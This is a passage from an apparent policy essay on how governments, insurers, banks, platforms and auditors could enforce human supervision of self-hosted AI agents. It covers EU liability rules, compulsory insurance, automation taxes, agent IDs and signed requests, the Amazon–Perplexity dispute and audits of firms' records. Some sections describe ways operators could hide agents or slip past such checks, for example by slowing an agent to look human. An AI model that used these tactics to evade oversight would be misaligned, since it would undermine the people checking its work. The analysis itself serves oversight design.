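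It is less clear how this applies to model weights. Moonshot and Alibaba publish weights partly to attract customers to paid services, so a court might decide that they act commercially. Some open-weight licences also restrict use too much to count as open source. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a developer could argue that the defect arose after someone else changed the model. This defence is weaker for developers of closed models, because they stay responsible for software and missing safety updates while the product is under their control.

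The bigger gap is in the kinds of harm the directive covers. Private individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use only for work, and the loss of personal data. Under the directive, the tenants could claim for their burns and furniture, but not if the agent wrongly added $2,000 to everyone's rent, because purely financial losses are excluded. The directive also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they lead to harm it does cover. Most mistakes in office work cost people money without injuring them. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive would not cover that lost money either.

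For the injuries it covers, the directive gives victims some help proving their case. A court can order the operator to hand over relevant records, and if the operator refuses, the court must presume the agent was defective. An operator that kept no logs could say it has nothing to hand over. But if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must still presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that one is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the agent did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a limit on delegation took the form of such a rule, injured people could help enforce it by suing.

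Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Germany's bill was due to take effect that day, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country changes its law, victims there generally can't rely on the new rules against a private company.

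A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with other kinds of loss. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims for lost money. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, courts could have presumed that a fault had caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise. They could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission completed the withdrawal that October.

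The debate reopened in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law and centre-right members answered that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The argument was mostly about companies that make AI. A resolution Parliament passed in 2020 would do more to address self-hosting, because it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems.

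### How insurance could put a price on supervision

Even strict liability does little to deter an operator with no assets, so some legal scholars want to add compulsory insurance. Few such operators would buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium insuring against losses he would otherwise never have to pay.

Suppose the law required the property manager to carry $5 million of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium for an unsupervised agent would be $50,000 a year, however few assets the company had. If the insurer could confirm that someone checked the agent's work, it could charge almost nothing, because supervision prevents the loss in this example. The small company would then save $50,000 by supervising, ten times as much as without insurance.

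The company still would not pay $60,000 for supervision. Insurance makes up for its lack of assets, but not for the victims who never win damages. Supervision would save the company more than it costs only if victims had more than a 60% chance of winning, or if courts increased damages to make up for a lower chance. The table shows the yearly amount each company expects to pay, in damages or premiums, if it leaves the agent unsupervised.

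| Rule | Company with at least $10 million | Company with $500,000 | Who buys $60,000 of supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $50,000 | $5,000 | Neither |
| Doubled damages | $100,000 | $5,000 | The rich company |
| Ordinary damages and full insurance | $50,000 | $50,000 | Neither |
| Doubled damages and full insurance | $100,000 | $100,000 | Both |

The option in the last row may not be available everywhere, because some American states forbid insurance against punitive damages. Giving victims better access to evidence would avoid that problem by raising their chance of winning.

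Compulsory insurance gives operators a financial reason to supervise their agents only if the insurer can observe supervision. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium for supervised and unsupervised agents. Because the insurance also pays the damages, the operator then has no financial reason to supervise. In Shavell's 1986 model, fully insured people whose insurers can't observe them take no care at all, which is worse than having no insurance requirement. Shavell's 2005 paper shows that it may then be better to require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps the operator's own money at risk, but it also excludes careful people who don't have enough assets.

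An insurer would need to know how many decisions the agent makes, which of them a person reviews, how long each review takes, and how often reviewers catch planted mistakes. It would also need to know when the operator changes the model or its instructions. A provider could supply some of this with the customer's permission. A self-hosting operator would have to supply it from its own logs, and it would pay a lower premium if it exaggerated its oversight. The insurer could ask for signed records from the hardware or make surprise visits, but both would be expensive for a policy that costs a few thousand dollars.

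An insurer could also refuse to pay a claim if the operator had lied. This would deter a company with assets to protect. An operator with no assets would lose only its cover, and its victims might get nothing unless the law made the insurer pay them first and recover the money later.

### Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies

Many firms may already have some cover without knowing it, because older liability policies do not mention AI. Insurers have started to add explicit exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) from general liability policies. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover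 company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use of AI, and even to a firm's failure to notice that someone else used it.

In July, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the standard forms. A lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for the risk instead. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

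These exclusions are a poor substitute for premiums that reflect how closely people supervise the AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for personal and advertising injury, removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. Read literally, that wording excludes injury from an advertisement that a lawyer checked line by line as well as from one that an agent published unsupervised, so the firm gets no credit for the lawyer's work. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the scope of the new exclusions.

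Losing insurance cover puts a rich firm's own money at risk, which could make it more careful. If a firm has few assets, the main effect is that victims go unpaid. A government that made insurance compulsory would have to ban exclusions for agents from the required policies, or firms would meet the requirement without any cover for their agents.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They set premiums from past claims, and there are few claims about unsupervised agents. Gallagher, an insurance broker, counted a 137% increase in AI-related lawsuits from 2024 to 2025, but most cases so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders. Those cases are little help in estimating how often an agent will misjudge a repair request. Insurers' existing questions about computer security may not help either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton,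 2026) reports that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Many self-hosted agents could also run the same popular model and make the same mistake in the same week, which would leave an insurer with thousands of claims at once.

A few companies sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. Another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million in October 2026. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

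If Harbor's approach worked on private machines, an outside company could once again see a self-hosted agent's actions and stop them. But operators would install the monitoring software and leave it running only if they needed the insurance. Large clients could create that need by requiring insurance in their contracts. Hinton also reports that most companies have not bought any AI-specific policy, so for now few operators have an insurer that monitors their agents.

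### What uninsured driving suggests

Car insurance gives some idea of how many people a compulsory scheme would miss. Nearly every American state requires it, but the Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that about 15% of drivers had none in 2023. Its 2019 estimates ranged from about 3% in New Jersey to 29% in Mississippi, so the uninsured share depends heavily on local incomes, prices and enforcement.

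An uninsured car is also much easier to detect than an uninsured agent. Police can check a car's number plate against a list of insured vehicles. British authorities also compare the vehicle register with an insurance database and write to owners whose registered cars don't appear in the database. They can do this because owners have to register their cars. A compulsory insurance scheme for agents would have no such register unless the government also required permits.

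The Council makes its estimate by comparing how often people file insurance claims for injuries caused by uninsured drivers with how often they file them for injuries caused by insured drivers. A government could copy this method for agents, but it would miss every case in which the victim never learned that an agent was responsible. This is less of a problem with car crashes, because the driver is usually at the scene.

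Insured drivers often have too little cover as well. Many states require only $25,000 for an injury to one person, partly because a higher minimum would make insurance unaffordable for poorer drivers. Legislators would face the same trade-off with agents. Full cover for a $5 million loss might cost a small company $50,000 a year, but cover of only $500,000 would again leave the company with a weak incentive to prevent harm.

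States deal with the remaining gap by requiring or encouraging drivers to carry insurance against uninsured drivers, or by paying victims from a fund. The EU directive also allows compensation schemes for cases where the liable company is insolvent. A fund like this would help the tenants but would not make the operator more careful, and if insured operators paid for it, they would be subsidising those who avoided insurance.

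### Harm without a plaintiff

Suppose every operator is insured, every victim who sues wins, and the property manager's agent never makes a mistake. The company dismisses the six people who used to handle repairs. Its expected liability is zero, because nobody has suffered a loss that a court would recognise. Employers may generally replace staff with machines, and competitors have no right to keep their customers.

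This is the main objection to relying on liability to limit delegation. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen through millions of lawful decisions like this one. No single person could show how much influence she had lost or which company had taken it. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges a similar difficulty with competition between AI developers. If one company's progress leads its rivals to take more risks, a court can't reasonably make the first company pay for what the rivals do.

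Liability could even speed up delegation. If better models reduced the property manager's yearly risk from 2% to 0.1%, the premium for an unsupervised agent would fall from $50,000 to $2,500, far less than a supervisor's salary. If agents became more reliable than people, insurers would have reason to charge more to cover human work. Liability encourages firms to use whichever method causes less compensable harm, even if it doesn't involve people.

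### Taxing automation instead

Economists often recommend taxes for harms that many people cause and many people suffer, such as pollution, because each business then pays for its contribution without anyone having to sue or trace a particular injury to it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

Existing taxes often favour automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%. A firm could therefore save on tax by replacing a worker with a program that was no better at the job. Removing that advantage would slow automation a little without requiring the government to define an agent.

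A tax on agents would be easy to collect from providers and hosting companies, which already count tokens and bill customers. But it would give firms a strong reason to self-host. Suppose hosts had to charge $100 a day for each agent. A firm with 20 agents would save $2,000 a day in tax by moving them to its own server, which costs about $220 a day. The tax office would then need some other way to count the agents. A tax on new chips would miss those already sold and would also fall on supervised work.

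Taxing companies' profits more and their wages less would be harder to avoid. A self-hosting firm can hide its agents, but it has to report its income and payroll whichever model it uses. Such a tax would also fall on businesses, such as mining companies, that make large profits with few staff for reasons unrelated to AI. It would miss anonymous operators who report nothing, and some firms would move their profits abroad.

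The tax rate would be difficult to set, because nobody knows how much influence people lose when a firm automates one more job. A tax high enough to keep people in most jobs would also raise little money from automation, because few firms would automate and pay it. A lower tax could raise a lot, but most of the delegation would go ahead. The government would then depend more on automated firms and less on workers for its income, much like the oil states that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

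## Checks by banks, platforms and other parties that agents deal with

An agent has to deal with other organisations to buy, sell or publish anything, even if its operator can hide it from the tax office. Suppose a small online camping shop runs an agent on its own machine, using an open-weight model. The agent chooses products, sets prices, orders stock from other websites, pays suppliers through a bank and lists tents on a marketplace. The bank and the marketplace have no access to the model, but either can refuse to deal with the agent.

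Public registers can set conditions too. Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the official register, so an agent can't set up a company there unless an identified person agrees to be a director. A government that cannot inspect every private server could require banks, platforms and registers to enforce a limit on delegation, but they could do so only as far as they can tell what an agent is doing and whether anyone supervises it.

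### Identifiers and signed requests

Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID with information that others can look up before dealing with that instance. He thinks IDs are most warranted for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that a unique ID could also link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

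A provider could issue IDs for the agents it serves, but a self-hosting operator would have to create an ID or get one from a registry. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. The camping shop could give its agent a local ID in seconds, but its bank's systems would not recognise the ID.

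*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to research. Each system gets a permanent number and a public page that lists its model and its human operator. A journal could ask for the number when someone submits a paper, but a researcher whose agent wrote the paper can submit it under her own name and omit the number.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a service that deals only with agents can require an ID from all of them, but that this is harder for a service that also serves people. If most visitors to a website are people, a missing agent ID is not suspicious.

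IDs can also be stolen, but signed requests make them harder to fake. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the subject, and its *Web Bot Auth* page lists protection against impersonation among the group's aims. Under the group's draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), an operator creates a private key and a matching public key, then publishes the public one. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key.

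A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the private key. It doesn't show whether anyone supervises the agent, or who holds the key unless another organisation has checked. Keys cost nothing to make, so the camping shop could sign its agent's requests and gradually earn its suppliers' trust. If it doesn't sign them, each website that recognises the agent as an agent decides whether to admit it, slow it down or block it.

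In September 2026 the draft was still at an early stage and not yet a standard. Signing is voluntary, so for now it mostly helps operators who want websites to recognise their agents.

### Card payments and bank accounts

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for purchases by AI agents. The details differ, but both replace the card number with a token that the network can tie to a particular agent. The cardholder proves her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and can limit what the agent spends. When the agent pays, the network checks that the agent is approved and that the purchase is within the limits.

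A token could also carry a limit on delegation. For example, the law might require the cardholder to approve every purchase above $500, and the network would decline any such payment she had not approved. This comes closer to checking supervision than any identifier does, because a person has to approve the purchase before it goes through.

An agent outside these schemes can still enter an ordinary card number at checkout. The bank's fraud software may decline the payment or ask the cardholder to confirm it. European law usually requires two proofs of identity for online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, but banks can skip this for business-only payment systems that regulators consider secure enough. A consumer's agent is therefore more likely to face this check than a company's.

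Banks also check identity when someone opens an account. An American bank must collect a person's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify who they are. For most companies, it must identify the main owners too. An agent can't pass these checks by itself, but it can use an account that its operator has already opened. The bank then knows who is responsible for a payment to a tent supplier, but not whether that person or the agent chose the supplier.

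An agent can avoid some of these checks by using cryptocurrency, because it can create a wallet without anyone's permission. The operator will usually have to prove their identity to exchange cryptocurrency for dollars at a regulated exchange, and the companies that issue the main dollar-backed coins can freeze them. But if two agents pay each other in cryptocurrency and never cash out, no bank sees the payments.

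### Credentials that prove someone is a person

If agents can hide what they are, a website could ask its human visitors to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. A government or another trusted organisation would issue at most one to each person, after a check that software can't pass, such as a visit to an office. The holder would have a different pseudonym on each website, so neither the websites nor the issuer could track the holder across sites.

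A website could refuse anyone without a credential, or allow only one account per credential. This would make it much harder for one operator to pose as thousands of people. It would not keep agents out, because a person can log in with her credential and let an agent take over. She could also lend or sell the credential. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use credentials to vouch for agents that act for them.

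The website could check that a person was still there by asking for a face scan before each important action. The camping shop's owner would then have to be at her desk, but she could scan her face 40 times a day without reading what she was approving.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A platform also needs a practical and lawful way to exclude an agent whose user wants it there. Amazon has been fighting Perplexity over this. Perplexity is an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The browser runs on the user's computer, but Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

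Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet agent in August 2025. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around the barrier. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping and for refusing to stop.

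In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though Facebook's users had shared their passwords with it (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). That ruling seemed to help Amazon in its case against Perplexity. In March 2026 a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused that order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)) and overturned it on 4 August.

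The federal anti-hacking law punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacts the website from its company's own servers, and Amazon can still bring other kinds of claim. In a footnote included in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges confirm that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

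The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The appeals court ruled only on the temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case.

A fully self-hosted agent would be harder for Amazon to fight in court, because its screenshots would never leave the user's computer. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user would be the one accessing Amazon. With no company like Perplexity to sue, Amazon would have to act against its own customers. It suspended some customers' accounts early in the dispute but later reversed that decision. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that suspending accounts may be the more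 appropriate remedy, since people are generally responsible for what their agents do. Amazon can close an account without a court's permission, but it loses a customer each time.

Amazon has also kept using technical blocks. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, which runs in Meta's cloud. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, so Amazon must have another way to recognise it. Traffic from a large company's data centres is probably easier to spot than traffic from a home computer.

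Meta and Amazon were discussing an end to the block in late November, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026), but it was still in force on 3 December. *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Walmart instead admits approved agents within limits that customers set. Amazon's right to exclude agents is unsettled, but its success in blocking Muse suggests that a platform can keep out a big company's agent without first winning in court.

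### Which delegated work reaches a checkpoint

How much a checkpoint can do depends on the work. The table divides the camping shop's delegated work into three kinds.

| Kind of work | Examples | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that look automated | Reading thousands of competitors' pages an hour, opening dozens of accounts | Unusual speed or volume, a data-centre address, or a signature |
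| Acts through the operator's own account | Paying suppliers, listing tents, emailing customers | A customer they know, but not who made the decision |
| Internal work | Choosing products, forecasting sales, writing software | Nothing until the shop acts on the result |

Websites are most likely to stop activity that looks automated, but an operator can make an agent look more human by slowing it down. An agent that opens one page every 30 seconds can still open 960 pages in eight hours. That is too slow for copying a competitor's whole catalogue but fast enough for ordering stock. These checks can therefore restrict mass automation, such as posting fake reviews, much better than they can stop a shop from replacing one purchasing clerk with an agent.

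When an agent works through its operator's account, a bank can do more by applying the same checks to payments prepared by people and agents than by trying to detect agents. For example, it could require a shop owner's fingerprint for every payment above $500. The shop could not avoid this check by hiding its agent. But the agent would already have compared suppliers and decided what to buy, and the owner would see only a supplier's name and an amount.

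Internal work never goes through checks by outside parties, and it includes much of what firms pay analysts, programmers and managers to do. Sometimes a bank can't see even the result of that work. For example, a bank sees a payment if an insurer's agent approves a claim, but nothing if the agent rejects it.

Stricter checkpoints could also lead people to work around them. If suppliers blocked the camping shop's agent, it could write a shopping list and an employee could place the orders. The shop would need a person, but the agent would still make the same decisions.

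These checks would enforce some of the limits that Kulveit and colleagues propose better than others. Banks and registers could fairly reliably prevent an AI system from owning a company or holding a bank account with no identified person behind it. They could also require a person to approve large payments. But they could not keep people in charge of the decisions that lead to those payments, and those decisions carry most of the influence.

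### Who else the checks would affect

Websites that try to block agents will also block people. Suppose a website has a million visits a day, 2% of them from unsupervised agents. Its software catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

agents blocked = 20,000 × 90% = 18,000

others blocked = 980,000 × 1% = 9,800

About 35% of the blocked visits would be mistakes, even though the blocking software is correct about 99% of the time. The real share could be higher, because a website can't easily tell a supervised agent from an unsupervised one. Some disabled people also rely on software that clicks and types for them, so their visits may look automated.

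Requiring proof of identity excludes people without documents. The World Bank has estimated that more than 800 million people have no official identification. They might not be able to get a personhood credential if governments issued it based on existing documents.

The checks would also give platforms more power over their competitors. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and a shopping agent may mostly ignore adverts. Amazon says it objects to Muse over security and openness, but Herrera reports that advertising and search are key issues in its talks with Meta. Advertising and search have nothing to do with whether a person supervises the agent. The Ninth Circuit also considered competition, finding that a ban on Perplexity's assistant "would impair consumer choice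 and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

Meta is large enough to negotiate with Amazon, unlike the volunteers behind a free agent program or a shop owner who built her own agent. An early *DRAFT Charter* for the IETF group warned against creating new "choke points" around bots' identity and barriers to new bots. If the law required every agent to carry an approved ID, whoever approved the IDs could exclude all self-hosted agents, including closely supervised ones.

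Legislators could reduce this risk by publishing the conditions for approval and requiring large platforms to admit any agent that meets them. Amazon would probably oppose such a law because it might have to admit Muse.

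## Whether most delegation would sit in large organisations that can be audited

Banks and platforms see little of a firm's internal work, so an inspector has to go into the firm and read its records to check it. No government could do that for every business that might own a server. It may not have to, because the argument for limits concerns the total amount of delegation. If a few thousand large companies and public bodies did most of the delegating, a government could audit them and accept that some freelancers and small firms would ignore the limit.

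Auditing large organisations can limit AI delegation only if they do most of the delegating and auditors can find out what they delegate. The evidence on both points is fairly good today, but it comes from an economy in which a firm needs many employees to produce a lot, and agents could change that.

### Output and jobs in large firms

The United States has 21,041 businesses with at least 500 employees and 36.2 million smaller ones, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). The large ones employ 54% of private-sector workers, pay 61% of wages and take in 65% of receipts. They produce 56.5% of GDP, although that figure relies on data that end in 2014. In Britain, 8,335 firms with at least 250 employees account for 40% of private-sector jobs and 49% of turnover outside finance, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Business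 population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025).

"A few thousand" is too low for the United States, where auditors would have to cover about 21,000 firms to reach two-thirds of receipts. Assets are more concentrated. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a century of data on the size of American businesses. The top 0.1% of companies now hold 88% of assets, up from 47% in the 1930s, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Ma worked. That is roughly 6,000 companies. But their share of assets exaggerates their importance for delegation, because a bank's loans count as assets and are a poor measure of how much work its staff do.

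These figures leave out government, which is a large employer too and already has auditors of its own.

### AI use by firm size

Large firms are also more likely than small ones to use AI. In the spring of 2026, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over the previous six months, use had grown among firms with at least 20 employees and had not changed significantly among smaller ones. But using an earlier version of the survey, which covered only AI used to produce goods or services, the SBA Office of Advocacy found that the gap between the largest and smallest firms had narrowed in the year to August 2025.

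Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used the newer survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32% of workers, so on average they had about twice as many employees as firms that didn't use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI.

Even so, 18% of America's 6.4 million employers is more than a million firms. Auditors could visit the largest of these, but not all of them.

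The survey is a poor measure of delegation, though, because it counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts adverts with a chatbot or a thousand agents settle claims. Among the firms that used AI, two-thirds used it to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. A better measure would be the number of decisions agents make without review in firms of each size, but no official survey collects that.

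### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

The hardware is more concentrated than output or jobs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined top speed.

Some of the other owners are also large and easy to find. Chinese companies have a share, as do AI developers such as xAI. Epoch AI's category of "other" owners includes smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI (CoreWeave is the largest), national projects that foreign governments support, research laboratories, and ordinary companies that buy chips for greater control or privacy. An insurer with its own server belongs in that last group, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown showing the group's size.

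It could be small and still matter. Suppose that companies kept 1% of the world's capacity in their own offices. Epoch AI puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 1% would fill 25,000 eight-chip servers. With 20 agents on each server, as in the earlier estimate for GLM-5.2, that would be:

25,000 × 20 = 500,000 agents

The 71% figure also describes who owns the chips, and owners rent many of them out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also sells Google's own models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI) used at the end of 2025. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.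 That is 38% of the world's working capacity if chips take three months to install, or about half if they take six.

Everyone else used the rest, for purposes ranging from recommending videos to running open-weight models. A thousand small firms could each rent a few chips from Amazon, and all their work would count towards Amazon's share. Amazon would know who they were, so concentrated ownership gives a regulator a short list of companies to ask for customer records, but it doesn't show that large organisations do the delegating. Finding that out would require the cloud companies' sales broken down by customer size.

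### Why large firms find it harder to cheat

Tax authorities also depend on firms' honesty about things that happen in private. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) tries to explain why people in rich countries pay most of their taxes even though audits are rare and penalties are low.

In their model, a firm and its employees could all gain by reporting lower wages than the firm really pays. But a large firm needs accurate records to operate, so many employees see the true figures. Any one of them might reveal the records after a quarrel with a manager, out of conscience, for a reward or by accident. In a simplified version, each of n people who know about the cheating has the same independent chance p of exposing it in a given year:

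chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a firm where 12 people know has an 11% chance of exposure that year. If 250 people know, the chance is 92%. A large firm therefore has good reason to comply even if it is seldom audited. Kleven and colleagues cite evidence from Mexico that payroll taxes are easier to enforce in larger firms, as the model predicts.

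Secrecy depends on how many people know, and that can be few even in a huge company. Volkswagen had around 600,000 employees when it was selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The deception lasted for years and came to light because outside researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

Delegation also reduces the number of people who know about it. If an insurer replaces 250 claims clerks with agents and a team of ten to oversee them, the yearly chance of exposure in this model falls from 92% to about 10%. The clerks who lost their jobs might talk, but they would know less about the firm's methods each year. A limit would be easier to enforce while firms still have most of their staff than after they have automated.

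### What the tax figures show about self-hosting

In the United States, people misreport 1% of income when someone else, usually an employer, reports it to the tax authority and withholds the tax. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023) gives 6% for income that others report without withholding, and 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, such as a sole trader's profits. These rates come from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns. For 2022, income with little or no outside reporting accounted for $179 billion of the $381 billion in tax that individuals were projected to underreport, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

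A Danish experiment found the same pattern. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income reported by third parties but substantial on self-reported income. The next year, some taxpayers received letters warning of an audit. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to deter.

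Large firms would not necessarily comply with a limit on delegation as well as they report wages. An employer that reports wages is reporting someone else's income, and it usually wants to report all of it because wages reduce its taxable profit. An insurer that reports how it uses its own agents is more like a sole trader who reports their own income. A provider or hosting company that reports on its customers is the closest match to an employer.

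The gap between 1% and 55% therefore supports reports from providers more strongly than it supports audits of large self-hosting firms. For those firms, the lesson about witnesses and records is the useful one. The IRS figures can't show how honestly large firms report on themselves, because the agency lacks good data on corporate income tax evasion.

### Audits of software licences

Software companies already audit what businesses run on their own computers. Vendors such as Oracle and SAP sell licences for a set number of users or machines, and their contracts usually let them check that customers stay within that number. An auditor runs a program that lists the installed copies, then compares the list with what the customer bought.

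Unlicensed use was still common in the Business Software Alliance's last large survey, published in 2018, which estimated that customers had not paid for 37% of the software on personal computers worldwide and 15% in the United States. The group represents software companies, which benefit from a high estimate, and its figures cover homes as well as offices. To find unlicensed use, it relies heavily on tips from current and former employees and advertises cash rewards for them, which fits Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's account of how cheating is discovered.

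Software licence audits have two advantages that audits of delegation would lack. A licence auditor mostly counts copies, whereas an auditor of delegation would have to judge whether a person considered a decision. The software company also earns money from each violation it finds. Moonshot would earn nothing by discovering that an insurer had let Moonshot's model reject claims unsupervised, so the state would have to pay for the audits or make firms pay.

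Even counting use can lead to disputes. In 2017 an English court ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP more fees because Diageo's customers and sales staff had used SAP's system indirectly, through another company's software. SAP had claimed about £54 million. A limit on delegation would produce similar disputes about whether a firm is delegating when an agent works through an employee's account.

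Many software companies have since dealt with copying by providing their programs through subscriptions, which let them check a customer's account every time a program starts. A developer that publishes its model's weights has given up that option.

### What an auditor would inspect

Suppose an insurer runs its own agents under a law that requires a person to consider every rejected claim. An auditor would compare several kinds of records, because the insurer could falsify any one of them fairly easily.

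| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Which decisions the agent made, and when | The insurer can edit or omit them |
| Hardware invoices, power use and cloud bills | How much work the agents could have done | They do not show what the work was |
| Payroll and working hours | How many decisions people could have reviewed | Staff may have been doing something else |
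| Approval records | Who approved what, how fast, and how often they disagreed | A click doesn't prove that anyone read the file |

Payroll is probably the best place to start, because the insurer also reports it to the tax authority and has little reason to invent employees. If the insurer rejects 600,000 claims a year and has 20 reviewers who each work 1,600 hours, the time available for each claim is:

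20 × 1,600 × 60 ÷ 600,000 = 3.2 minutes

If a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviewers could have handled at most 192,000 claims, and the insurer would have to explain the other 408,000.

The auditor can check computing in a similar way. A server with 20 GLM-5.2 agents can produce about 60 million tokens a day. If the insurer's logs show 1,000 claims a day at 20,000 tokens each, the claims account for only a third of that capacity. The server may have been idle, used to test new software, or used for work that the insurer didn't log. Counters on the chips could help distinguish these cases if the auditor can trust them.

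Next, the auditor could pick rejected claims at random and trace each one back through the records. If 5% of rejections had no review, a sample of 60 would include at least one unreviewed rejection about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). This only works if nobody has falsified the records, so the auditor should also interview reviewers without their managers present and ask what they remember of particular cases.

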